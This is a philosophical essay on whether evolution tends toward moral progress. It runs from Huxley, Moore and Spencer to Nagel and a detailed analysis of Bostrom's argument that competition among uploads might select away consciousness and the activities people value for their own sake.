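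If the cosmic process produced everything, though, it also produced the people who fight it. In *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), the Scottish philosopher Andrew Seth remarked that Huxley's conclusion looked something like a recantation, coming from the prophet of evolution, and questioned whether society was really an artificial world at odds with nature. Huxley had partly answered this in a note to the lecture. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the ethical process is part of the cosmic one, just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. In an introduction he added in 1894, he illustrated the point with a walled garden. The gardener is as much a product of nature as the weeds, but the garden lasts only while he keeps them out.

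That answer removes the contradiction, but it doesn't justify Huxley's claim that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what succeeds in the struggle for existence. In his own example, wolves refrain from attacking each other during a hunt, and this restraint helps them survive. The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin collected many more such cases in *Mutual Aid* (1902), which began as a reply to Huxley's earlier essay. Selection has also favoured parents who feed their young. Anyone who always did the opposite of what selection favours would have to let their children starve, so evolution is no better as a guide to what we should avoid.

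### Williams and the wicked process

George Williams thought Huxley had judged nature too kindly. In a 1988 article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, he argued that what is the case in the biological world normally ought not to be. Huxley had called nature morally indifferent. Williams thought "indifferent" could describe the weather, but not natural selection, which he saw as a process that maximises selfishness.

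Infanticide in langur monkeys is the kind of behaviour he had in mind. A male that takes over a troop often kills the infants his predecessor fathered. A nursing mother seldom conceives, so if the newcomer waits, he may lose one of the two or so years he can expect to control the troop. If he kills her infant, she is soon fertile again, and his own offspring have more time to grow up before the next male arrives and does the same. A tendency to kill infants can spread this way even though the troop raises fewer young.

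Williams also found less good in nature to weigh against the bad than Huxley did. By 1988 biologists could explain much of the kindness among animals by its benefits to relatives, who carry copies of the same genes, or to the helper when others return the favour. He regarded human morality as an accidental capability that selection had produced "in its boundless stupidity", even though selection normally works against its use.

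This verdict conflates two meanings of selfishness. A gene is "selfish" in the biologist's sense if it has effects that help it spread. It can spread by making a mother love her child, and her love is not selfish. The primatologist Frans de Waal made this objection to Williams and others in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). He thought apes' sympathy for each other was real and that human morality had grown out of it.

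Williams was right that infanticide is not a malfunction. Selection will keep producing it wherever the conditions for it persist, so a progressivist can't dismiss it as a flaw that evolution will eventually remove. But selection also favours maternal love, and the fact that it favours a trait doesn't show whether the trait is good or evil. We need some other basis for judging infanticide evil and maternal love good.

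### Good by definition

Someone could avoid that problem by saying that "good" just means "favoured by evolution". The philosopher G. E. Moore thought any such definition was a mistake, which he named the naturalistic fallacy in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that goodness is simple, cannot be analysed in non-moral terms, and is distinct from every property the sciences study. He found the fallacy in evolutionary ethics and in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham.

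Moore tested a definition by turning it into a question. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can understand that question and disagree about the answer. They can also say without contradicting themselves that the tapeworm has evolved a long way from its ancestors and that this has not made the world better.

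The open-question test shows that "good" and "more evolved" differ in meaning, but it doesn't quite show that they refer to different things. "Is water H₂O?" was an open question before people knew any chemistry, and the answer turned out to be yes. So a progressivist could say that being good and being more evolved are the same property, and that this is a discovery rather than a definition. But chemists had evidence, because they could split water into hydrogen and oxygen and burn the two together to get water back. Nobody has comparable evidence about goodness, and parasites that evolved from less harmful ancestors look like evidence against the progressivist's claim.

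Moore took Herbert Spencer as his main example, though Moore was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the chapter of *Principia Ethica* that deals with Spencer, he says that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a clearer case. Spencer argued at length in *The Data of Ethics* that peaceful, cooperative conduct belongs to the last stages of evolution, and then announced that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore objected that Spencer had shown such conduct to be more evolved but had offered nothing to show that it is better. He inferred that Spencer must have been partly influenced by the idea that being more evolved and being better are the same.

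The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Spencer calls Moore's judgment misplaced because Spencer was a utilitarian, someone who judges conduct by the happiness it produces. In 1863 Spencer wrote to John Stuart Mill to object to being considered an opponent of utilitarianism, and said that happiness was the ultimate end. When T. H. Huxley accused him of confusing the good with the survival of the fittest, Spencer replied that "fittest" and "best" were not equivalent. He agreed with Huxley that human beings bring an "ethical check" to the struggle for existence.

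This defence succeeds against the crude charge, but Moore had anticipated most of it. He pointed out that in the next chapter of the *Data*, Spencer makes the value of more evolved conduct depend on whether life is pleasant on the whole, and he took Spencer's main view to be that pleasure is the only good. If that is right, Spencer didn't define goodness as being evolved, but he did have to show that the more evolved is always the more pleasant, a claim Moore called an "extremely difficult generalisation".

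Moore also found a mistake in how Spencer combined the two ideas. Spencer thought it was enough to show that evolved conduct produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one way of living supports a thousand years of life in total, each with a surplus of one unit of pleasure, and another supports a hundred years, each with a surplus of twenty. The first is better by Spencer's two conditions because it produces more life, but anyone who thinks that pleasure is the only good should prefer the second, which has a total surplus of 2,000 units rather than 1,000. Spencer seems to have valued the quantity of life for its own sake without saying so.

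Moore allowed that evolution might have made things better on the whole. He saw no fallacy in believing this, but pointed out that it is an ethical judgment, which requires examining what evolution has produced and deciding what each product is worth. Someone who had made that judgment would have little further use for evolution as a guide, except to find out what is possible and how to bring it about. He added that evolution in the sense of improvement happened under particular conditions and is not a law of nature. Under different conditions, the same natural laws would lead to the extinction of humanity.

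### Julian Huxley answers his grandfather

Julian Huxley thought the opposition between evolution and ethics could be overcome. He gave his lecture "Evolutionary Ethics" at Oxford in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather's lecture in the same series. *Evolution and ethics* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947) contains both lectures, with an introduction and a conclusion by Julian.

Julian Huxley first widened the meaning of evolution. T. H. Huxley had mostly meant the struggle for existence, but Julian included the development of lifeless matter before it and of human societies after it. Societies change mainly through what people teach each other, so they can improve without natural selection. In this wider sense, the fight against the ape and the tiger in human nature is a later stage of evolution rather than a rebellion against it. The two men would have agreed about nearly everything a person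 ought to do, and much of their disagreement is about how broadly to define "evolution".

Julian then used psychoanalysis to explain conscience. A small child loves its mother but is furious with her when she thwarts it. The child represses the anger and feels guilty about it, and Julian thought this early guilt makes moral obligation feel absolute in later life. He didn't claim that this made the commands of conscience correct, since infants build their consciences before they can reason, and adults have to correct the results by experience.

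Of the many directions evolution has taken, Julian Huxley picked out the one that leads to higher organisation and new possibilities, and so to creatures that value some of their experiences for their own sake. He called this the most desirable direction of evolution, and concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities, especially those people value for their own sake, and to respect and develop human individuality.

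These are attractive principles. But evolution has also often produced parasites, so something other than evolution must explain why that direction isn't the desirable one. "New possibilities" can't explain it, because a new method of torture is a new possibility. The explanation comes from "valued for their own sake" and respect for individuals, both of which Julian assumed rather than derived from evolution. He could reply that evolution gave him those values, but it also gave other people theirs, including the men his country was at war with in 1943. His grandfather had already made the same point about thieves and murderers.

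The lecture therefore assumes a standard and then finds a part of evolutionary history that meets it. This is a legitimate way to argue for the second possible link, that evolution causes things that are good by a standard we already hold. Whether that claim is true depends on what evolution has caused.

### More mind, more pain

If happiness is good and only minds can be happy, then a planet with minds has something valuable that a planet of bacteria lacks. It also has pain, which T. H. Huxley called a "baleful product of evolution". He thought that pain increases in amount and intensity as animals become more highly organised, and that it is greatest in civilised people, because their memory and imagination bring regret about the past and dread of the future as well as pleasures.

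An increase in the capacity to feel multiplies whatever balance of pleasure and pain a life already has. Suppose a creature's pleasures exceed its pains by two units, and its descendants feel everything ten times as strongly. Their pleasures will exceed their pains by twenty units. If the creature had two more units of pain than pleasure, the same change would give its descendants twenty more. So the growth of minds is an improvement in this respect only if pleasure outweighed pain to begin with.

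The number of young that some species produce gives some reason to doubt that what evolution favours is good. A female cod can release several million eggs in a year. If the population is steady, about two of the young she produces in her life survive to breed, and the rest are eaten or starve, most of them very early. Nobody knows whether a larva a few days old can feel anything. If it can, most cod that have ever lived had short lives that ended badly.

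In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from a model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Zach Groff and Ng reported in 2019 that the original model contained an error, and that once they corrected it the balance could go either way. A simplified model of the same type shows why. Suppose feelings work as rewards for success, E, and penalties for failure, S. An animal needs a certain gap between the two to be motivated, so

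E + S = K.

Strong feelings use up energy and attention, and the cost of a feeling of strength x is x raised to some power a. If a fraction p of animals succeed, selection should favour whatever combination has the lowest average cost,

p·Eᵃ + (1 − p)·Sᵃ,

and for a greater than 1 this is lowest when

E/S = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(a − 1)).

Let one animal in a hundred succeed, and let K be 100. The totals for a hundred animals are then roughly as follows.

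| Effect of doubling a feeling's strength | Total enjoyment | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises 2.8 times (a = 1.5) | 100 | 1 |
| Cost rises 4 times (a = 2) | 99 | 99 |
| Cost rises 8 times (a = 3) | 91 | 904 |

A failure rate of ninety-nine in a hundred is compatible with a blissful, evenly balanced or miserable nature, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out a lot. A serious injury can end an animal's chances of breeding in a minute, while no single meal can improve them as much, which may be why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. However, an animal in constant agony could not use pain to tell which of its actions were harmful.

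Groff and Ng found that the balance between enjoyment and suffering may lean further toward suffering for creatures with more intense experiences, which is the opposite of what a progressivist needs. Their result is an illustration based on parameters they thought plausible, not a measurement.

A better argument for progress is that large-brained animals tend to have few young and look after them. Most elephant calves survive their first years, and if early death is the main source of misery, an elephant population has much less misery per birth than a cod population. People have reduced suffering and early death further with anaesthetics and vaccines. But they also use their intelligence to raise and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and many of these live in conditions that their keepers would not claim are pleasant. Whether human minds have so far increased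 or decreased the happiness on Earth is an open question, and anyone who argues for progress by counting only human lives leaves out most of the lives affected.

Pleasure may not be the only thing that counts. Moore himself thought that affection and the enjoyment of beauty were the greatest goods, and someone who agrees could hold that they make the growth of mind worth a great deal of pain. This position is respectable, but it needs an ethical defence, because the fossil record has no bearing on how much pain these goods are worth.

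### A purpose in nature

Moore expressly left aside "metaphysical presuppositions" when he objected to evolutionary ethics. If nature aims at the good, then we could learn something about value from the direction of evolution. Teilhard believed on religious grounds that nature has this aim. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, proposed a version of this view without God in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012).

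Nagel argued that physics and natural selection can't fully explain consciousness, reason or objective value, and suggested that nature may contain further laws that favour some events because of what they lead to. If ordinary chemistry made five reactions equally likely and only one was a step toward living cells, such a law would make that reaction occur more than one time in five, without anyone intending it. He called this natural teleology, and thought the universe was "gradually waking up" through it.

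Nagel's argument from value starts with a dilemma that the philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. Natural selection shaped our attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. Creatures that hated pain would have done well whether or not pain is really bad, so if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, it would be a coincidence for our attitudes to match them. Street concluded that there are no such facts. Nagel accepted her reasoning but rejected this conclusion, because he was more certain that pain is really bad than he was of the Darwinian account. He concluded instead that the account must be incomplete. He also suggested that "there is life because life is a necessary condition of value".

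The geneticist H. Allen Orr replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2013 that the living world doesn't look like the product of such laws. Evolution has produced millions of species of bacteria and fungi and some 300,000 species of flowering plants, none of which has a mind. Lineages also often lose complex features, as cave animals lose their eyes, and Orr asked why such reversals would keep happening if nature had a destination.

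Nagel could answer that the bias is slight and shows only in a few lineages, but then it would be hard to distinguish from no bias at all. He was also unwilling to treat our existence as a fluke. Because of the observation selection effect, however, the mere fact that minds arose is poor evidence for laws that favour them.

Even if Nagel is right that some laws favour creatures for whom things can go well, things can also go badly for those creatures. On his own view, the badness of pain is as real as the goodness of pleasure. A universe that tends toward value in his sense might contain more pleasure and more pain, and we would still have to ask which is greater.

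### A plague that kills every mammal

Hardly anyone says outright that the fitter deserve to inherit the Earth. But Bostrom suspects that the idea persists, as deference to the natural order or a half-belief that might makes right, and that it could lead people to do nothing while something fitter replaced them. As a counterexample, he imagines a plague that kills all the mammals. The pathogen would have proved fitter than its victims, but its success would not be good.

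Chytridiomycosis is a fungal disease that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were presumed extinct. The fungi responsible spread across several continents, partly through the trade in live animals, and were very successful in biological terms. The biologists who study them have not concluded that this success made the streams better off, and they would describe the decline of the frogs as a loss.

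## Bostrom's 2004 argument that selection may discard what we value

Bostrom used the example of a plague to reject the idea that whatever wins in evolution deserves to win. Most of "The Future of Human Evolution" concerns less obvious winners that are more intelligent and more intricately organised than we are, but might still contain nothing anyone should care about.

Bostrom concedes more to progressivists than Gould did. He accepts that life has progressed, counts the longer lives and greater knowledge of the last few centuries as progress, and supposes that complexity will keep rising.

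### The steps of the argument

He wrote the paper as an essay and did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Complexity has risen over the history of life, and consciousness and the activities people value for their own sake have appeared along the way.
2. Consciousness and these activities became common because they, or the abilities behind them, helped our ancestors reproduce in the conditions of the time.
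3. Technology may change those conditions drastically, above all by creating minds that copy easily and come apart into reusable pieces.
4. Nobody has a strong reason to think that conscious minds, or minds that enjoy themselves, would be the fittest kind in the new conditions. Nobody has a strong reason to think they wouldn't be.
5. Competition in the new conditions could still produce more complex and more intelligent forms of organisation.
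6. Complexity could therefore keep rising while everything of value shrank or vanished, and past progress is no assurance against this.
7. If valuable kinds of mind do turn out to be less fit, and nobody intervenes, other kinds will end up with most or all of the world's resources.
8. Only a power without rivals could intervene successfully for long.

Steps 1 to 6 are Bostrom's case against the Panglossian view. They don't depend on his other objection, the observation selection effect. He also leaves out sudden extinction and lineages that became simpler, like the tapeworm's.

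Bostrom says that he isn't predicting the bad outcome, and that "a more agnostic stance better reflects the available evidence." Someone can be agnostic in this sense without putting the chance of disaster at one half. If they put it at 10 per cent, they could still accept all eight steps, as long as they didn't treat the history of life as a reason to stop worrying about that risk.

Bostrom had been more certain five years earlier. In a letter to the editor, Bostrom (1999) complained that the posthumans in an article by the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling were too much like people. Evolution theory "predicts", he wrote, that life forms that have shed every human trait that doesn't help them reproduce will soon dominate the posthuman world. The 2004 version is better, because evolutionary theory implies that whatever reproduces best will spread, but we can't use it to predict which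 traits will help reproduction in an environment nobody has seen.

This retreat makes the conclusion a little too easy to defend. Almost anything might happen in the far future, so a bare possibility shouldn't trouble a progressivist much. The scenarios have to be likely enough to take seriously, and Bostrom claims only that they are "not quite as improbable as they might appear." He supports this with an account of why evolution has gone well for us so far.

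### Why past progress is weak evidence

A restaurant opposite a factory might be full every lunchtime for thirty years because the factory's workers eat there. That record is excellent evidence that the restaurant will be full tomorrow, but poor evidence about next year if the factory is about to close. If step 2 is right, the history of valuable traits is similar. It is evidence of what selection did while those traits increased fitness, but poor evidence of what selection will do if they stop increasing it.

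A progressivist could reply that minds have already survived many changes in conditions, including the move onto land, ice ages, and the shifts from foraging to farming and from farms to cities. This reply is reasonable and gives the record some weight. But throughout those changes, every vertebrate mind stayed inside one skull, took time to grow, and couldn't rent out its memory to another mind. The technologies in step 3 would remove these conditions.

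Bostrom uses birth control to show how quickly a change in conditions can separate what people want from what selection favours. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but hardly anyone wants this. Our ancestors didn't need to want descendants, because they wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed. Contraception now lets people have sex without having babies, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our dispositions no longer maximise reproduction in our surroundings and selection hasn't yet adjusted them.

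Bostrom expects that evolution would catch up if technology and society stayed as they are now. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to contraceptives. Culture could raise fertility sooner. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman had nine children, and the sect had grown even though many members left. If a group like this began as one person in a thousand and doubled every generation while everyone else's numbers held steady, it would make up half the population after ten generations. But demographers had already reported by 2009 that Hutterite families were getting smaller. This weakens the example, because cultural norms that keep fertility high for a while can change.

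The disequilibrium matters to the larger argument because modern prosperity depends on it. If an economy grows at 3 per cent a year and its population at 1 per cent, income per person doubles in about 35 years, but if the population grows at 5 per cent, it halves in the same time. Population growth has stayed below economic growth because people don't want as many children as they could have, and because human reproduction is slow. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature.

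An upload, a hypothetical human mind run as software after a brain scan, would not face the second limit because its copies would be adults from the start. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads, or of artificial intelligences, might double in days. At one doubling every ten days, a single upload would have about 97 billion copies after a year. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to copy themselves. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth tends to keep most people near subsistence. On Bostrom's account, the two centuries since then, which seem to contradict Malthus, may have been only a temporary period in which people reproduced slowly.

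Poverty of this kind would make selection harsher. A rich population can sustain many unprofitable habits, but a mind near subsistence that uses slightly more computing time than its competitors may not earn enough to keep running.

### Minds in pieces

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers later learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, which he calls modules, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of maintaining its own. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between them. Uploads that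 prefer to do everything themselves are like people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted over time.

In Bostrom's scenario, consciousness could disappear without any upload deciding to abolish it. Suppose a whole mind uses 100 units of computing a day, spread over ten kinds of task, and renting a module for any one of them saves five units. An upload that rents one module uses 95 units, and one that rents all ten uses 50. The computing needed for one whole mind can therefore run two that have outsourced everything. Each rental makes economic sense, but by the end it may be unclear whom the modules are working for.

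This would be a catastrophe only if modules from different minds worked well together and the resulting assemblies lacked consciousness, or at least any welfare of their own.

Bostrom admits he doesn't know whether modules would combine well. A mathematics module might need a close fit with a particular language module, and both with a particular executive, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), which Bostrom cites, Ronald Coase asked a similar question about companies, namely why firms exist if they could buy every service on the market. He answered that finding suppliers and making contracts costs something, so a firm does for itself whatever would cost more to buy. Whole minds might survive for the same reason. Bostrom replies that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Once people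 can copy modules at will and connect them at high speed, the best design could be quite different.

He is equally cautious about consciousness. He says that our view of the new assemblies should depend on what exactly they are like, and he compares them with things that already exist above and below the level of a person. A multinational corporation is very complex, but few people think that it feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and we dissolve corporations without worrying about their suffering. A surgeon who removes a piece of brain that causes epilepsy doesn't wrong the piece. If everything left in the world were like a corporation without employees, or like a module that no longer belongs to anybody, the world could be rich and full of brilliant technology with nobody there to benefit, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". He thinks conscious machines could matter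 as much as people do, and he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, but he worries that the machines that outcompete the rest might not be conscious.

The scenario needs both conditions, so it is less likely than either. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in four, leaving aside whether anyone will ever make an upload. That is still far too high to ignore if everything valuable in the world is at stake.

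### Work without leisure

In the second scenario, minds remain whole and conscious but lose nearly everything that makes their lives worth living. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the things that people enjoy for their own sake. We enjoy them because doing so was adaptive for our ancestors. He asks why these things should remain adaptive, and imagines that the fittest way to live might be endless repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

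When uploads earn barely enough to keep running, even a little leisure could be fatal. If an upload earns 100 units by working all day and needs 95 to keep running, it can spend at most a twentieth of its time not working. An upload that spends a tenth of its day with friends earns 90 and can't cover its costs.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that play could evolve despite seeming to be a handicap because it was presumably adaptive, and therefore productive in evolutionary terms. Young animals that chase each other may be learning to hunt, for instance. He warned that the productive activities of the future may not be ones we value, and may not even involve any consciousness.

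This scenario seems more plausible than the other because it assumes only that constant work gives a competitive advantage over a life with some pleasure in it, and that selection has enough time to act on the difference. It doesn't require a theory of which machines are conscious.

### Could showing off save art and play?

People do many things that look useless for survival, and they did them long before contraceptives or supermarkets, so the disequilibrium doesn't explain them. Biologists have a good explanation for some of them, which could weaken Bostrom's argument. A peacock's tail signals health because it is a burden. Only a healthy peacock can bear a very extravagant one, so a peahen that prefers such tails gets a healthy mate. If jokes, music and poetry work the same way, future minds might keep them as proof of quality.

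Suppose an upload can win a contract worth 10 units by proving that it is clever. It can prove this by writing a witty poem, which takes a clever upload 6 units of effort and would take a dull one 14. The clever upload gains 4 by writing the poem, while the dull one would lose 4, so it doesn't write one. The poem is a reliable signal because it takes too much effort for a dull upload to profit from it, and poetry therefore survives even if no one in the economy is sentimentally attached to it.

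Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that this would happen.

Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves wouldn't need. But people also show off to impress allies and intimidate rivals, and uploads would presumably still have both. Bostrom quotes a writer who counts road-building and Moon landings as this kind of display.

Better methods of proof might also replace display. Banks check a loan applicant's statements and certificates of ownership, not the applicant's watch. Similarly, an auditor might inspect an upload's mind directly and certify that it is clever. If the audit costs 1 unit, an audited upload makes a profit of 9, compared with 4 for the poet, and poets become rare. This is probably the strongest of the three doubts, since software is much easier to inspect than an animal. It assumes that clients can trust the auditor and that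 uploads will let strangers inspect their minds.

A signal can be costly without being valuable in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and gang violence and expensive fashions are also costly displays. Selection would favour signals that were hard to fake, which in a world of software might be solutions to pointless computations. Bostrom contrasts the nightingale's song with the toad's croak and says nobody can tell which one future signals would resemble.

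He doesn't think that these doubts rule out a future full of music. They are reasons not to count on one.

### A smaller share or a smaller number

Bostrom calls minds that keep both their consciousness and their pointless enjoyments "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek for a flourishing life. He distinguishes two senses in which other types might outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, and even multiply, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks toward zero.

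He gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how different the two can be. Start with 990 eudaemonic agents and 10 rivals. Let the eudaemonic agents grow at 1 per cent a year and the rivals at 2 per cent, compounding continuously. The ratio of eudaemonic agents to rivals after t years is

99 × e^(−0.01t).

Their share has fallen to 1 per cent when this ratio is 1 to 99, so

e^(0.01t) = 99 × 99 = 9,801, and t = 100 × ln 9,801 ≈ 919 years.

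(If growth compounds once a year instead, it takes about 933.)

| Year | Eudaemonic agents | Rivals | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 300 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 460 | 98,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 600 | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 20% |
| 919 | 9.7 million | 961 million | 1% |

The eudaemonic agents have increased nearly ten-thousandfold but are now a tiny minority. Their share depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, so it would have fallen just as fast if they had grown at 10 per cent and their rivals at 11.

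The outcome in the last row of the table isn't obviously bad. The rivals in this example take nothing from anyone, and there would be 9.7 million eudaemonic agents in year 919 with or without them. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that such a decline in share "may or may not qualify" as an existential disaster, depending on how much potential was lost. By the later paper he had decided that it would be a disaster, because the rivals, which he compares to a fire, would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

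His later judgment is right if resources are limited and the faster-growing type reaches the unclaimed ones first. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's work on races to colonise space, in which settlers who spend everything on further settlement arrive before those who stop to enjoy themselves. But he also allows that rivals might do eudaemonic agents more good than harm if they increased total wealth and shared some of it. The effect on value depends on how much the eudaemonic agents have compared with what they would otherwise have had, and their percentage of the total can be a misleading guide to that.

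Once the population stops growing, a minority with a falling share also falls in number, unless something protects its property. Suppose there is room for only 1,000 agents and the rivals can push others out, with the same difference of one percentage point. The shares then follow the same path as in the table, but 1 per cent of the population is now ten agents, and after about 1,150 years less than one member of the minority is left.

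Perfectly enforced property rights would prevent this, though Bostrom doubts that anyone could enforce them perfectly against far more powerful rivals. The rivals might steal openly or get governments to pass laws in their favour. A change of values could do the same damage without any theft. If 1.5 per cent of eudaemonic agents became rivals each year, their annual growth of 1 per cent would become a decline of half a per cent, and their numbers would halve every 139 years. Agents that can edit their own minds might even give up their hobbies before competition hurt them, if they could see that the hobbies would eventually ruin them.

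Voluntary support might not save the eudaemonic agents either. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they may spend the money on something else.

However, Bostrom doesn't think open conflict would always eliminate eudaemonic agents. Unlike competing species of grass, advanced minds might be able to negotiate, bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. When a war began, the sides would want recruits, and some eudaemonic agents might bargain for guarantees from the side that went on to win. They would then be permanently safe, although the war would have wasted a great deal. Bostrom assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

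### One power without rivals

His remedy is to reach such a settlement without the war by creating a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level of world organisation. A singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds without losing ground to a competitor that did neither. It could be anything from a democratic world government to a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. He warns that a singleton might also increase some risks, such as permanent global tyranny, and says that what to do now is a separate question.

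Bostrom adds that the world may be moving toward a singleton anyway, since people have tended to form ever larger political units. He cites Wright's *Nonzero*, which he calls persuasive, as his source for this trend. Citing a progressivist's trend is a little odd in a paper about the danger of trusting trends, although Bostrom says only where the trend would lead if it continued.

### What Bostrom took from biologists

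Although Gould and Bostrom both criticised evolutionary progressivism, Bostrom did not build on Gould's work. His 2004 paper mentions Gould in only one footnote, which cites *Wonderful Life* as opposing Wright's view on whether progress was to be expected. The references do not include *Full House*, in which Gould compares the evolution of complexity to a drunkard's walk beside a wall.

Bostrom's main argument doesn't depend on Gould being right either, because Bostrom assumes that complexity will keep rising. If Wright was right instead, Bostrom's worry might even be stronger, because the competition between groups that Wright described could also reward an organisation that had replaced its conscious members with something that used fewer resources.

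Bostrom draws on biology in the passages about display, taking his account of the peacock's tail from the Israeli zoologist Amotz Zahavi and citing the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller on sexual selection. Elsewhere he draws more on economics, particularly the work of Hanson, who had been writing about uploads since 1994.

The word "Panglossian" can also mislead, because Bostrom uses it to criticise a forecast about which traits will exist later and whether they will be good. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had made the word famous among biologists by using it to criticise a way of explaining the traits that organisms already have. In their 1979 paper, "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", they accused their colleagues of inventing a use for every feature of an organism, much as Voltaire's Pangloss thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles. The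 spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on arches. They make a good place for mosaics, but no architect put them there for that purpose.

Someone can be Panglossian in one sense and not the other. Bostrom comes close to being Panglossian in Gould and Lewontin's sense, since he assumes that play and consciousness evolved because they were useful and that selection would remove them if they stopped being useful. If some of what we value is a spandrel, a side effect of something minds can't do without, it might last whether or not it is useful.

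### From a mailing list to a book chapter

The people among whom Bostrom developed his argument nevertheless knew Gould's. The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, discussed *Full House* on their mailing list within months of its publication. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (1997) opened the discussion on 7 January with *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, which summarized the drunkard's walk and McShea's tests. The result surprised him because he would have expected competition between species to increase complexity. Robin Hanson (1997) replied the same day that Gould's argument "made perfect sense" to him. Another member was less sure, and pointed to the growth of brains.

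The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1997) asked the next day whether progress and growing complexity weren't different things, since a more complex system isn't necessarily more efficient. Bostrom's paper depends on a similar distinction, though Sandberg was talking about efficiency rather than value. Broderick also remarked that Gould's argument had little bearing on cultural change, which was a sensible limit because people who design their successors aren't taking random steps away from a wall. The paper shows no sign that Bostrom drew on this discussion, but he posted his 1999 letter to the same list.

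A draft of the paper circulated in May 2001. That month Hanson was arguing on the list that undesigned evolution might still determine the future of the biosphere, because in some scenarios with uploads it would select the values of our descendants. Bostrom thanks Hanson, Wei Dai and Rebecca Roache for comments, so the influence may have run in either direction. *Existential Risks* cites the draft as a working paper and summarises it in an eleven-step appendix, which Bostrom describes there as a suggestive narrative and not a proof. Michael Wilson (2004), in a post of 1 October to SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, quotes Bostrom's announcement that he had finally completed the essay, "half-written" since 2001. The essay appeared that year in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy.

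The text on Bostrom's website is a later revision that cites works from as late as 2009, so its exact wording may not date from 2004. But the substance is older, since the 2002 appendix already contains the tax on minds without hobbies, the singleton, and the two meanings of "outcompeted". It also uses "if" where the 1999 letter used "predicts".

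## Would consciousness, enjoyment and cooperation go on being selected?

Bostrom's 2004 argument depends on the claim that there is no strong reason to expect conscious minds that enjoy themselves to remain the fittest. Philosophers, economists and Kurzweil have proposed reasons to expect this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has questioned whether selection would act on some kinds of machines at all.

### Does consciousness do any work?

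If consciousness does something useful that no unconscious system does as efficiently, selection should keep it, just as it keeps eyes in animals that live in daylight. In 1874 T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. William James replied in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that this would leave unexplained why eating when hungry feels good and why burns and suffocation feel bad. If feelings had no effects, selection couldn't have matched them to what helps and harms us, and being burned could just as easily have felt good.

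This is a good argument that feelings were useful to our ancestors. It is weaker for machines, because it leaves open whether something without feelings could do the same job, the way a smoke alarm reacts to fire without being in pain.

Functionalists hold that a mind is conscious because of how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one such theory, the global workspace theory, in 1988. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. A driver who hears a siren can then remember the rule about ambulances, look for a gap, warn a passenger and turn the wheel. On this view, any machine that broadcasts information in the right way would be conscious too, and a flexible agent seems to need some broadcasting of this kind.

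But other designs might coordinate a machine just as well. The brain's workspace holds only a few items at a time. Bostrom's modules, connected at high speed, might send each message only to the modules that needed it. They could then work together without a workspace, and on Baars's theory they would not be conscious.

Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can guess where a light is far more often than chance. They rarely act on this information unless someone asks them to guess. Consciousness therefore seems to help people make unprompted use of what they perceive, although some perception goes on without it. This is evidence of how human brains divide work between conscious and unconscious processes, and engineers may design systems that divide it differently.

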